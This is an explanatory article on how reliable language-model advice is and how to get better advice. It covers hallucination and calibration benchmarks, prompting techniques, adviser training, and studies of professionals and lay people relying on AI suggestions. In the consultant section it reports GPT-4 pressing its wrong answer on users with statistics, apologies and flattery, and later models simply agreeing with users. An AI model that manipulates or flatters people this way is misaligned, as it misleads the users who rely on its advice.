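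NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* presents research on security advice from language models. It recommends manufacturers' documentation, government guidance and academic research over forums, marketing and pages written to rank well in search results. It also warns that a correct instruction can be dangerous for a particular reader. For example, if a woman is being stalked by a partner who controls her phone, following accurate steps to change a setting could reveal her plans, provoke him or destroy evidence.

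Even a careful check of the facts in a reply can miss a bad recommendation, because the recommendation can be wrong when every fact is true. For example, models told people to walk to the car wash because walking saves fuel, although the car had to be there to be washed. Checking the facts in a reply also doesn't show what it left out. The best protection against omissions is the director's own list of unusual facts, written before she asked.

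### Why the model's confidence doesn't settle it

Asking the model how sure it is would be quicker than any of this. But models differ widely in whether they admit to not knowing something. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers subjects such as law, health and business. The test has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

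rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In October, it reported 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

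A rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of all answers are wrong, because the formula leaves out the questions that the model got right. The firm's published scores allow a rough conversion for three of the models:

| Model | Guessing rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% |

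Argon made the fewest mistakes but also gave the fewest correct answers, so it may be the better choice for someone who can't easily check the answers. Someone who can might prefer Opus.

A buyer comparing models needs figures from the same test, because figures with the same name can measure different things. In its September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, which it changed to 2 per cent later that day, according to Fortune (2026). Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 50 per cent, a gap that makes sense only if the two were counting different things.

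Stated probabilities are often too high as well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving. They removed 13 that were already solved, unclear or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 62 per cent. It solved nine, or 10 per cent, which is a remarkable number of open problems but far fewer than it predicted.

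The forecasts were still useful for ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 per cent or more, compared with five of the other 70. With only nine successes, that pattern is uncertain, but it suggests a modest use for the ratings. A user with ten claims to check could ask the model to rate its confidence in each and start with the lowest, without treating the ratings as accurate probabilities.

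Some models do much better on easier questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It scored each answer by (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.81. A person who guesses among four options and states 25 per cent each time averages 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was newer than several models that beat it.

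All these tests use questions with a right answer, so they can't show whether a model's stated confidence of 80 per cent about the premium range is justified.

### Signs of generic advice

People who read many model replies learn to distrust certain features. Khaitan and colleagues, who include working mathematicians, describe a model confidently announcing a "wonderful insight" and then making no progress for hours. In its summary, the University of Duisburg-Essen advises managers to treat a recommendation to pursue both strategies as a warning. In a study featured on the NYU site, experts reviewed answers to 900 security questions and repeatedly found outdated or incomplete guidance, wrong steps and recommendations for more security products than the user needed.

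These signs differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Sign | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Great confidence | It ranked open problems somewhat usefully, but was far too high |
| Outdated guidance, wrong steps, needless products | Experts found these faults repeatedly in security answers |
| A recommendation to do both | ChatGPT often gave one when free to do so; the researchers didn't measure whether it was worse advice |
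| Stock vocabulary, such as "boundaries" | Models used it more than people did; the study didn't score the advice |
| Frequent mention of the user's details | Raters found such replies well tailored; the study didn't test whether the advice depended on the details |

The faults in the second row are directly harmful, but only an expert can recognise them. Anyone can spot the signs in the last three rows, but they are weak evidence of quality. A cliché can appear in good advice, and advice that mentions every fact in the prompt can still be bad.

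A better test is whether the reply would also suit someone in the opposite situation. If a paragraph about the premium range would apply just as well to a firm whose customers buy only on price, it doesn't help the director choose. This test is quicker than changing a fact and asking the model again, but less reliable.

### A test set for an organisation

An organisation that uses a model for hundreds of decisions can't run every step each time, but it can test the model in advance on its own cases. Reiter, a computer scientist who writes about evaluating language software, recommends small informal trials to find out whether a model can help with a task at all, but notes that they don't show how often the model invents things or how robust it is. For work in law or medicine, he would start with the requirements and quality criteria, then evaluate possible systems against them.

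The most useful test material is a private collection of past cases in which the usual advice would have been wrong, along with some ordinary cases. The organisation should use the documents as they stood on the day of the decision. People who write up a case afterwards tend to put the fact that proved important in the first paragraph, which makes the case far too easy.

Known outcomes help, but they don't prove which advice was right. A company that chose a premium range and lost money may have been unlucky, and nobody knows how the low-cost range would have done. At least two specialists who don't know the outcome should therefore agree on what the right advice was at the time. They should also identify the decisive fact and write a variant of the case in which that fact is different. Because the variant never happened, its answer can rest only on their agreement or on a fixed rule such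 as "the cheapest bid wins". If they can't agree, the case and its variant shouldn't go into the test set.

As with the paired medical cases, a model should get credit for a pair only if it is right about both versions. Scoring each version separately can hide a complete failure to use the decisive fact. Suppose every pair offers two options and the right answer switches between the versions:

| Model | Single versions right | Pairs right |
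|---|---|---|
| Ignores the decisive fact | 50% | 0% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Always uses the fact correctly | 100% | 100% |

Testing 40 pairs, with five runs of each version, takes 400 requests, which software can send overnight. With that many pairs, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the test can distinguish a good model from a poor one but can't rank two similar ones. It also helps to have colleagues who handle such cases answer a sample, without seeing the models' replies, as a baseline.

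Graders need a rule for replies that reach the right recommendation on false grounds. Artificial Analysis uses a strict one in its version of a test from Harvey, a legal software company. It gives no credit to work that contains a material fabrication, even if the work meets every criterion. The test has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law, and three judges grade each piece of work.

Keeping the cases private prevents a later model from learning the answers in training, and client confidentiality usually requires it. The more immediate risk is that staff will keep rewriting the chatbot's instructions until it passes. The score would then be little guide to how the chatbot handles anything beyond those 40 pairs, so staff should hold some pairs back for a final check.

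The whole test set needs to run again whenever the model or its harness changes, because a newer version can be better overall but worse at something that matters. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's general index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, where it was more likely to leave out key facts.

A total score can stay the same while individual answers change. GPT-4o got 39 of its 50 questions right both before and after Satla and Nagaraj relabelled the options, but five right answers had become wrong and five wrong ones had become right. After an update, someone should therefore read the pairs that the old version passed and the new one fails. If most of them involve the same kind of fact, such as a deadline or a licence, staff know which cases to stop sending to the model until a later version passes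 those pairs.

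## Asking for advice that fits the case

When a recommendation fails these tests, the user can often get a better one by changing the request. She may want more varied answers, to see alternatives to the default, or an answer that suits her case better. A prompt that makes the answers more varied may not make any of them suit her case better.

Take the job offer whose letter fixes the salary and treats any counter-offer as a refusal. The recommendations in this table are invented:

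| Request | Recommendations | Varied? | Right for this letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I negotiate? Give me five different answers." | Ask for more by email; ask by phone; ask for a bonus; ask for more holiday; ask for a company car | Yes | No, all five are counter-offers |
| The question with the clause pasted in | Accept | No | Yes |
| The question with the clause, and a request for different answers | Accept now; accept and raise pay at the first review; decline and stay in the current job | Yes | Yes, none is a counter-offer |

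The first request gets her five recommendations instead of one, and she could lose the job by following any of them. A longer list might have included "accept", but she would have had no reason to pick it, because the prompt doesn't include the fact that rules out the other answers.

### Prompts for more varied answers

Zhang and colleagues, who found that raters favour familiar text, also designed a prompt to counteract the effect. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several replies at once, usually five, each with its probability. The user can also ask for only unusual replies, such as those with a probability below 10 per cent, and lowering this limit makes the replies more varied.

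When a prompt asks for one joke, the most typical response is the most typical joke, but a prompt that asks for a set of jokes with their probabilities typically gets a set that resembles the range of jokes in the pretraining text, including some rare ones.

By embedding scores, the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one piece at a time. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

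| | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes, while adding the probabilities produced nearly all of it for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the probabilities added little on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, it covered 90 per cent of the valid ones when asked only to list them all and 84 per cent when also asked for probabilities. A user who wants a shorter prompt can therefore start by asking for a list.

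Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from verbalized sampling as smaller ones and lost less quality. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on creative writing, simulated conversations, factual lists and mathematics questions, but not on advice.

The probabilities are meant to show how typical a reply is, so "accept at once, 4 per cent" means that the model would seldom give this advice, not that the advice has a 4 per cent chance of being right.

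Telling a model to be original has a more limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, on 12 topics with 15 models. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. All five rewordings made the replies more varied, as measured by embedding scores.

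A language model then labelled the main idea of each reply. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the replies that the labeller could classify. But the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the metaphors.

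A prompt can also specify what kind of difference the user wants. Jain and colleagues added instructions to prompts based on their types of question, so that a request for a story, for example, also asked for a different tone, genre or structure. These instructions made replies more varied only where variety was useful. Someone with a job offer could likewise ask for different decisions rather than different ways to negotiate.

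Another option is to use several models, since replies from different models tend to be less alike than replies from one. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that the embeddings of one model's replies varied in 17 independent directions on average. The poet prompt raised this number to 29, and pooling replies from all 15 models raised it to 44 without any rewording. However, the pool held 750 replies, compared with 50 from each model, so it could vary in more directions.

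### Supplying the facts

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one reading, from underspecified ones, which are clear but leave out information needed to answer them. "Should I negotiate?" is underspecified. The question doesn't mention that the letter is unusual, so a model can answer as if the offer were ordinary, without saying so. The user may not notice the omission, because people seldom know what information a model lacks.

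In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. They collected 203 cases in which junior researchers rephrased a question after reading the first answer. In 176 of them, the final question added information missing from the first. Of these first questions, 45 per cent lacked limits such as a place, period or population, 37 per cent lacked exact terms, and 33 per cent lacked preferences about the answer.

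The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. Leaving out the limits, or replacing an exact term such as "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers", usually made the reports significantly worse at meeting the original need. Leaving out preferences did less harm. The citations stayed about as accurate, so a report can be well sourced and still answer the wrong question. If an employer in Jersey asks about notice periods, saying that she is in Jersey will probably help more than saying that she would like a table.

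Context did less in the trendslop study, but the descriptions there may not have contained a decisive fact.

Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, sorted 16,447 real requests for advice by how people phrased them. In about one in nine, the user wrote at length but gave little usable detail. Only 19 per cent of the replies to these requests gave a direct answer, compared with 67 per cent for a group of ordinary requests. The models asked questions in only 8 per cent of these cases, compared with 7 per cent for ordinary requests and 12 per cent for short, personal requests that were openly vague.

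These figures don't prove that the phrasing caused the difference. Nearly half of the requests come from a collection published by 2024, so current models may respond differently. Still, someone who pastes in the whole history of a dispute may get better advice if she ends with the decision she has to make and the facts that limit it.

### Having the model ask first

A user can't supply a fact that she doesn't know is relevant, but a model could ask for it. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how often models ask for missing information. They took real requests and removed information, so that a request to summarise an article in five points on its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knew the missing details and revealed one only when the model asked about it.

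On the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may ask more often.

The researchers then tried to make Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, ask more often. They scored each final answer from 0 to 1, combining the share of the user's goals and details that it covered with the share of its assumptions that were right:

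| Version of the model | Vague request: asked | Vague request: score | Complete request: asked | Complete request: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 2% | 0.38 | 2% | 0.58 |
| Told to ask | 47% | 0.50 | 43% | 0.59 |
| Trained to ask | 91% | 0.67 | 5% | 0.74 |

Telling the model to ask clarifying questions improved its answers to vague requests, but a complete request improved them more. The instruction also made the model question many users who had already supplied every detail. Its questions were no better than before, recovering about 0.4 missing details per round, compared with 0.9 after training. The simulated user answered every relevant question, so the improvement would probably be smaller in real conversations. The score measures whether an answer matched what the user wanted, not whether the advice was good.

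*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often tell that a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but rarely mention the ambiguity when they answer. Adding retrieved text made them even less likely to ask for clarification. A user who attaches a contract should therefore also ask the model what is missing, since the attachment may make it less likely to ask questions.

When models do ask questions, these can be as generic as their advice. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), models without special training mostly asked obvious questions about a lesson plan, such as what the learning outcomes were, while a model trained to gather information asked how to adapt the lesson to the students' needs. Human raters favoured the trained model's questions by 42 per cent and its finished outlines by 28 per cent.

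A checklist in the prompt can improve the questions without any training. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) gave five models 30 requests for advice, along with profiles of invented people. For example, someone who wants to train for a marathon may have a heart condition that makes the usual plan dangerous. The checklist marked six kinds of fact as unknown: health, deadlines and stage of life, money and dependants, past attempts, other roles, and feelings. With it, the models mentioned about twice as many relevant gaps in their information, and all five gave less harmful advice.

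In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers answered the model's questions from the person's profile and asked for advice again. On a five-point scale, usefulness rose by 0.27 to 3.51 with the checklist and fell by 0.11 without it. But the model's first reply had scored 3.72 when the prompt included a short summary of the person, so supplying facts at the start again worked better than waiting for questions.

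Models given a summary invented information in 3.7 to 11.7 per cent of replies, compared with at most 1 per cent when they had neither a summary nor a checklist. Adding the checklist to the summary cut this to between 1.7 and 4 per cent. Language models did the scoring, so the small differences in usefulness are only suggestive, but a user who relies on a chatbot's memory has good reason to ask what information it still lacks.

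### Training a better adviser

Users have to remember to use these prompts, but developers can change how a model responds by default. Kumar and colleagues tried to make OLMo 3 comfort users, challenge them or give practical help, depending on the situation, without the enabling and cynical replies that imitation had produced.

The researchers first checked whether the standard assistant could challenge people constructively, and found that it could but seldom did. In 8 per cent of the cases that called for such a challenge, at least one of six replies offered one. On a smaller set of posts, this rose to between 22 and 23 per cent when the prompt described the approach of a human reply.

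Kumar and colleagues then compared 13 training recipes:

| Type of recipe | Number | What the model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3 | Human replies, either alone or after a plan or a reconstructed line of reasoning |
| Selected replies | 5 | Its own replies, which the researchers chose at random, by quality, or by closeness to the human approach |
| Live feedback | 3 | Rewards for new replies that matched the human approach or were of high quality |
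| Two stages | 2 | Selected replies close to the human approach, then rewards for quality |

OLMo usually wrote six candidate replies to each post, three of them with guidance from the human reply. A language model then judged which came closest to the human approach, regardless of wording. Some human comments were poor, so the researchers corrected the approach that the replies were compared with. They took a cynical comment as a sign that the post needed a constructive challenge, and an enabling comment as a sign that it needed support.

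The best recipe trained OLMo on the closest replies and then rewarded it for quality. Two language models scored the results:

| Recipe | Used the target approach | Challenged when it should | Challenged when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (three recipes) | Lowest of all | 53–56% | 12–15% |
| Closest replies only | 33% | 40% | 4.5% |
| Closest replies, then quality | 41% | 51% | 6.4% |

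With the two-stage recipe, the model challenged people almost as often as it did with imitation when a challenge was needed, and about half as often when it wasn't. Rewarding quality alone improved the replies but produced a warranted challenge only 29 per cent of the time. Even with the best recipe, the model missed the target approach in most cases.

In a second human study, 159 people with experience of giving advice compared four versions of the model without knowing which was which. They placed the two-stage model above the standard assistant in 56.3 per cent of comparisons when judging what would help in the longer term (95 per cent interval 52.4 to 60.1), and in 49.5 per cent, about even, when judging what the person would want to hear now.

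The human raters also saw more potential for harm in them, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the language models that scored the replies had predicted a fall of 0.36 points. The models had also predicted a gain of 0.98 points for truth and accountability, but the raters saw a gain of 0.15.

Another experiment gives one reason to distrust such scores. One language model picked the best of 64 replies to each post, and a second model scored its choices. The second model's scores showed only 28 per cent of the improvement in approach that the first model's scores had shown, and 56 per cent of the improvement in quality. Training a model to score well with one automatic judge can therefore produce gains that shrink when a different judge scores the replies. Neither human study measured whether the advice helped the people who had asked for it.

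### Which remedy to try first

No study has compared all these remedies on the same cases, so any order of preference has to draw on separate tests. For a user with five minutes, a sensible order is:

1. State the decision, the place and dates that apply, the exact terms, and whatever makes the case unusual. Paste in the relevant clause rather than describing it.
2. Ask the model to list what it doesn't know and to ask the two or three questions most likely to change its recommendation. Answer them.
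3. If the choice is still open, ask for three to five different decisions and the conditions under which each would be best.
4. If there is time left, send the completed request to a second model.

Asking for variety is the third step because the first two remove options that don't fit the case. Someone who wants ideas for an advertising slogan can skip those two steps, since many answers would work.

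A team with a budget should begin with a request form that requires the same facts, and add a checklist of commonly missing facts to the chatbot's instructions. Both are cheap and work with any model. The team can test each change on its private pairs of cases, including some complete requests to see how often the chatbot asks needless questions. If the chatbot still fails on the pairs, the next step is to try a stronger model.

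Training comes last, because it requires a model that the team can modify, many examples of good advice, and people to check the results. Those people should score potential harm themselves before anyone uses the new version, because the automatic judges in the OLMo study were wrong even about whether potential harm had risen or fallen.

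## Deciding how far to rely on the advice at work

Raters can like advice that doesn't help the person who follows it, so to learn whether a model's advice helps, researchers have to compare how people do with and without it. Most of these experiments used models that are now old. But many of their findings concern how people choose among a model's suggestions, which a better model doesn't automatically change.

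### Business owners in Kenya

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to internet cafés. A random half could use WhatsApp to message an assistant based on GPT-4. The other half received business guides, which almost nobody used. Both groups reported their revenue and profit over the next two months.

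The researchers had tailored the assistant's instructions to Kenya, so that it would suggest relatives and savings groups before venture capital to an owner who needed money. It gave three to five suggestions for each question. The researchers also told the owners that the advice might be wrong and to describe their business in detail.

The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, appeared in the journal Management Science. It compares owners whose businesses had been doing better or worse than the median before the experiment:

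| Owners | Estimated effect of the assistant | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | None detectable | 0.32 |
| Weaker half | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | Over 15% better | 0.09 |

The p-value is the chance of an effect at least this large if the assistant made no difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. These values come from the online appendix by Otis and colleagues and are adjusted for the number of comparisons. The loss among weaker owners is therefore better established than the gain among stronger ones. The working paper's 95 per cent interval for the stronger owners ran from a slight loss to twice the estimated gain. The difference between the two halves is also fairly well established, with a p-value of 0.02, and the researchers planned that comparison in advance.

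The researchers found no sign that stronger owners asked better questions, which would have been the obvious explanation. They trained software to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was in the stronger or weaker half, and it was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. It did no better with the assistant's replies.

Weaker and stronger owners reported different changes to their businesses. Weaker owners with the assistant were about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than those without it. Stronger owners more often described specific changes, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

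A discount is easy to adopt but can be expensive. Suppose a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. A 10 per cent discount halves the profit on each item, so the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. An owner who knows her customers come for the location might see that a discount won't make them buy twice as much.

However, the evidence that discounts and advertising caused the losses is thin. Among owners without the assistant, 55 per cent of the stronger half mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41 per cent of the weaker half. The assistant thus raised weaker owners to about the level already normal among stronger ones. The same measures may suit a business with healthy margins and hurt one without them, but Otis and colleagues inferred this from short descriptions of what owners had changed. In an earlier version of their paper, from February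 2024, they instead attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks.

Many of the assistant's suggestions were generic. The most frequent entry in the researchers' list was "Community Engagement", which came up 59 times, but five differently worded versions of a loyalty scheme came up 104 times in total. GPT-4 is several generations old, and an owner using a current model might get a question about margins before a suggestion to offer a discount. The owner would still have to decide which suggestions to follow.

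### Consultants and a clue in the interview notes

In another 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and found that weaker performers gained the most. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) gives the figures that *Organization Science* published in March 2026. On an exercise about developing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more subtasks and worked about 25 per cent faster, and graders rated their work about 32 per cent higher. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test improved by 31 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the upper half.

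In a second task, consultants advised a company on its brands. The spreadsheets suggested one answer, but remarks in the interview notes pointed to another. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants answered correctly. With GPT-4, 70.6 per cent did, and among those who had also received a short introduction to writing prompts, 60 per cent did. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the decisive fact in the notes, and many consultants followed its advice.

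The researchers called this uneven ability a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that a model can do one task but fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. The exact limits they found in 2023 are now out of date. A current model might well catch the clue in the notes, but users can't tell from a fluent answer alone when it has missed one.

The Kenyan business owners had to choose among suggestions more than the consultants in the product exercise did. In the exercise, most of what GPT-4 produced was usable, so a weak consultant was unlikely to do badly by using it. The average Kenyan owner received about two dozen suggestions of mixed quality and could act on only a few.

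In Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, researchers describe how 72 consultants tried to check GPT-4's answer to the brand case by questioning it about its recommendation. GPT-4 responded with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery, but kept its original conclusion. Pradhan and colleagues found that some later models mostly go along with the user instead. Arguing with a model is a poor check, since whether it keeps or changes its answer doesn't depend reliably on who is right. The researchers in Walsh's article advise people to check facts outside the chat.

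### Doctors with right and wrong advice

Medical trials can measure the harm from bad advice more directly, because the researchers know the correct diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan that tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each then worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

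Doctors given sound advice by the model scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. About 70 per cent consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, though they could have ignored it. The trial had no group without a model, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

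In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer with sources from a system built on Llama 4 Scout. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered the questions without advice, so the doctors might have made some of the corrections anyway.

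When a doctor was wrong and the system was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 64 per cent of the time. When the doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 35 per cent of the time. These rates help to estimate when advice is worth having:

change in accuracy = W × a − R × b

Here W is the share of cases where the person is wrong and the model is right, and a is how often the person accepts the advice in those cases. R is the share where the person is right and the model is wrong, and b is how often the person accepts the wrong advice. In the dermatology study, W was 23.2 per cent and R was 6.5 per cent, and the calculated gain was 12.6 points. The actual gain was 11.8 points because people also changed a few other right answers to wrong ones.

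Suppose someone is right in 70 per cent of cases without help and has the same two rates, 64 and 35 per cent. The model is right in 90 per cent of ordinary cases but only 40 per cent of unusual ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's:

| Cases | Person wrong, model right | Person right, model wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27% | 7% | +15 points |
| Unusual | 12% | 42% | −7 points |

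If one case in ten is unusual, overall accuracy still rises by about 13 points, so the average does not show that decisions in the unusual cases are worse.

Sources that seemed to support the system's advice made the dermatologists more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted right advice 77 per cent of the time when they judged that at least one source supported it, and 34 per cent of the time otherwise. When the system was wrong, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the system's answer, compared with 23 of 25 where none did, though these numbers are small. Reading the sources was still useful, because the system was right on 93 per cent of questions where most of the doctors thought a source supported its answer and 66 per cent of the others.

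Everyday practice may be safer than these experiments suggest. The hospital trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between doctors' notes written after a patient had used a chatbot and other notes, either overall or in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This result doesn't rule out occasional copying, and a chatbot that prepares a consultation has less influence than one that proposes a diagnosis.

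### Who notices advice that doesn't fit

Recognising bad advice often takes the same knowledge that would have made the advice unnecessary. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong:

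| Radiologists | Usual accuracy | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate to begin with, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. Even then, the most experienced readers made mistakes more than half the time. The researchers made up the suggestions themselves, without a language model, so the percentages don't carry over to chatbots. A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a similar pattern elsewhere, with trainees and non-specialists agreeing with wrong AI advice more often and people deferring more when an answer was hard to check.

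People without medical training have even less knowledge with which to judge the advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each person had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

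| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with models did, and was better at naming a relevant condition.

Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message left out important details in 16 of them. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models still named a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of all conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. About 34 per cent of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39 per cent of those users then listed, so users were hardly better at picking the right suggestions than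 if they had picked at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the same kind of bleeding around the brain in similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone with a real headache may describe it better. The three models were also much less capable than those of late 2026, which ask more questions. But testing a newer model on complete written cases wouldn't show whether the problem has gone away. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between such a case and what a lay person types.

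Better software can probably narrow this gap. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered users of a Google health app one of three chatbots to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Two followed a structured procedure, and the third had minimal instructions. Clinicians judged that the structured chatbots fitted the patient's circumstances better and were about as safe. Their users were also more likely to feel prepared. The researchers surveyed users straight after the conversation, so they could not tell whether the appointments went better.

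Telling people to be careful seems to help less. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to criticise AI output, and the Kenyan owners knew that the advice might be wrong. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, even consultants warned about wrong answers didn't challenge GPT-4. People can't tell from a warning which of five suggestions is the bad one, though none of these results proves that warnings are useless. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan experiment, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access". He also pointed to some evidence that human coaches can supply the expertise a user lacks.

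### When the model beats the available help

People can also be too cautious and reject good advice. The dermatologists rejected the system's right answer in 61 cases where their own was wrong, and accepted its wrong answer in 17 where their own was right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors that found a similar problem. Doctors with access to a model scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

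Later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In another, from 2026, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they received its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors and model together did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial. Microsoft's diagnostic system outscored generalist physicians on simulated cases. These findings suggest that a human who overrules a strong model may make the outcome worse on well-described cases with a known answer.

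It is fairest to compare the assistant with the help a person would otherwise have had. For most Kenyan owners, that was a guide they didn't read. Only one of the 640 mentioned it when describing changes to the business. The assistant cost a few dollars per owner, while most training programmes cost hundreds. It may well have helped strong owners who had no mentor, but it may have left weak ones worse off than if they had had no help.

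Someone who can't afford a specialist therefore shouldn't assume a model's advice is better than none. The model is a good substitute when she needs an explanation or a list of things to find out, since a mistake there would do her little harm. When she is about to act on a recommendation she can't judge, she may do better to take a smaller step or wait.

### Four questions before relying on advice

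These experiments suggest four questions to ask before acting:

1. How unusual is the case?
2. How costly would a mistake be?
3. Can somebody check the result before it does harm?
4. Would the user notice advice that fits the case badly?

The questions correspond to parts of a simple estimate:

expected loss = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that nobody notices in time × cost of the mistake

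An unusual case raises the first factor. A good check or an experienced user lowers the second. Few people can put exact numbers on any of this, but rough answers are enough to choose a row in this table:

| Can somebody check the result before harm? | Is a mistake costly? | Is the case ordinary, and would the user notice a poor fit? | How far to rely on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no | Try it, and keep it if it passes the check |
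| No | No | Yes or no | Follow it, and accept some mistakes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Treat it as a draft, and test it before deciding |
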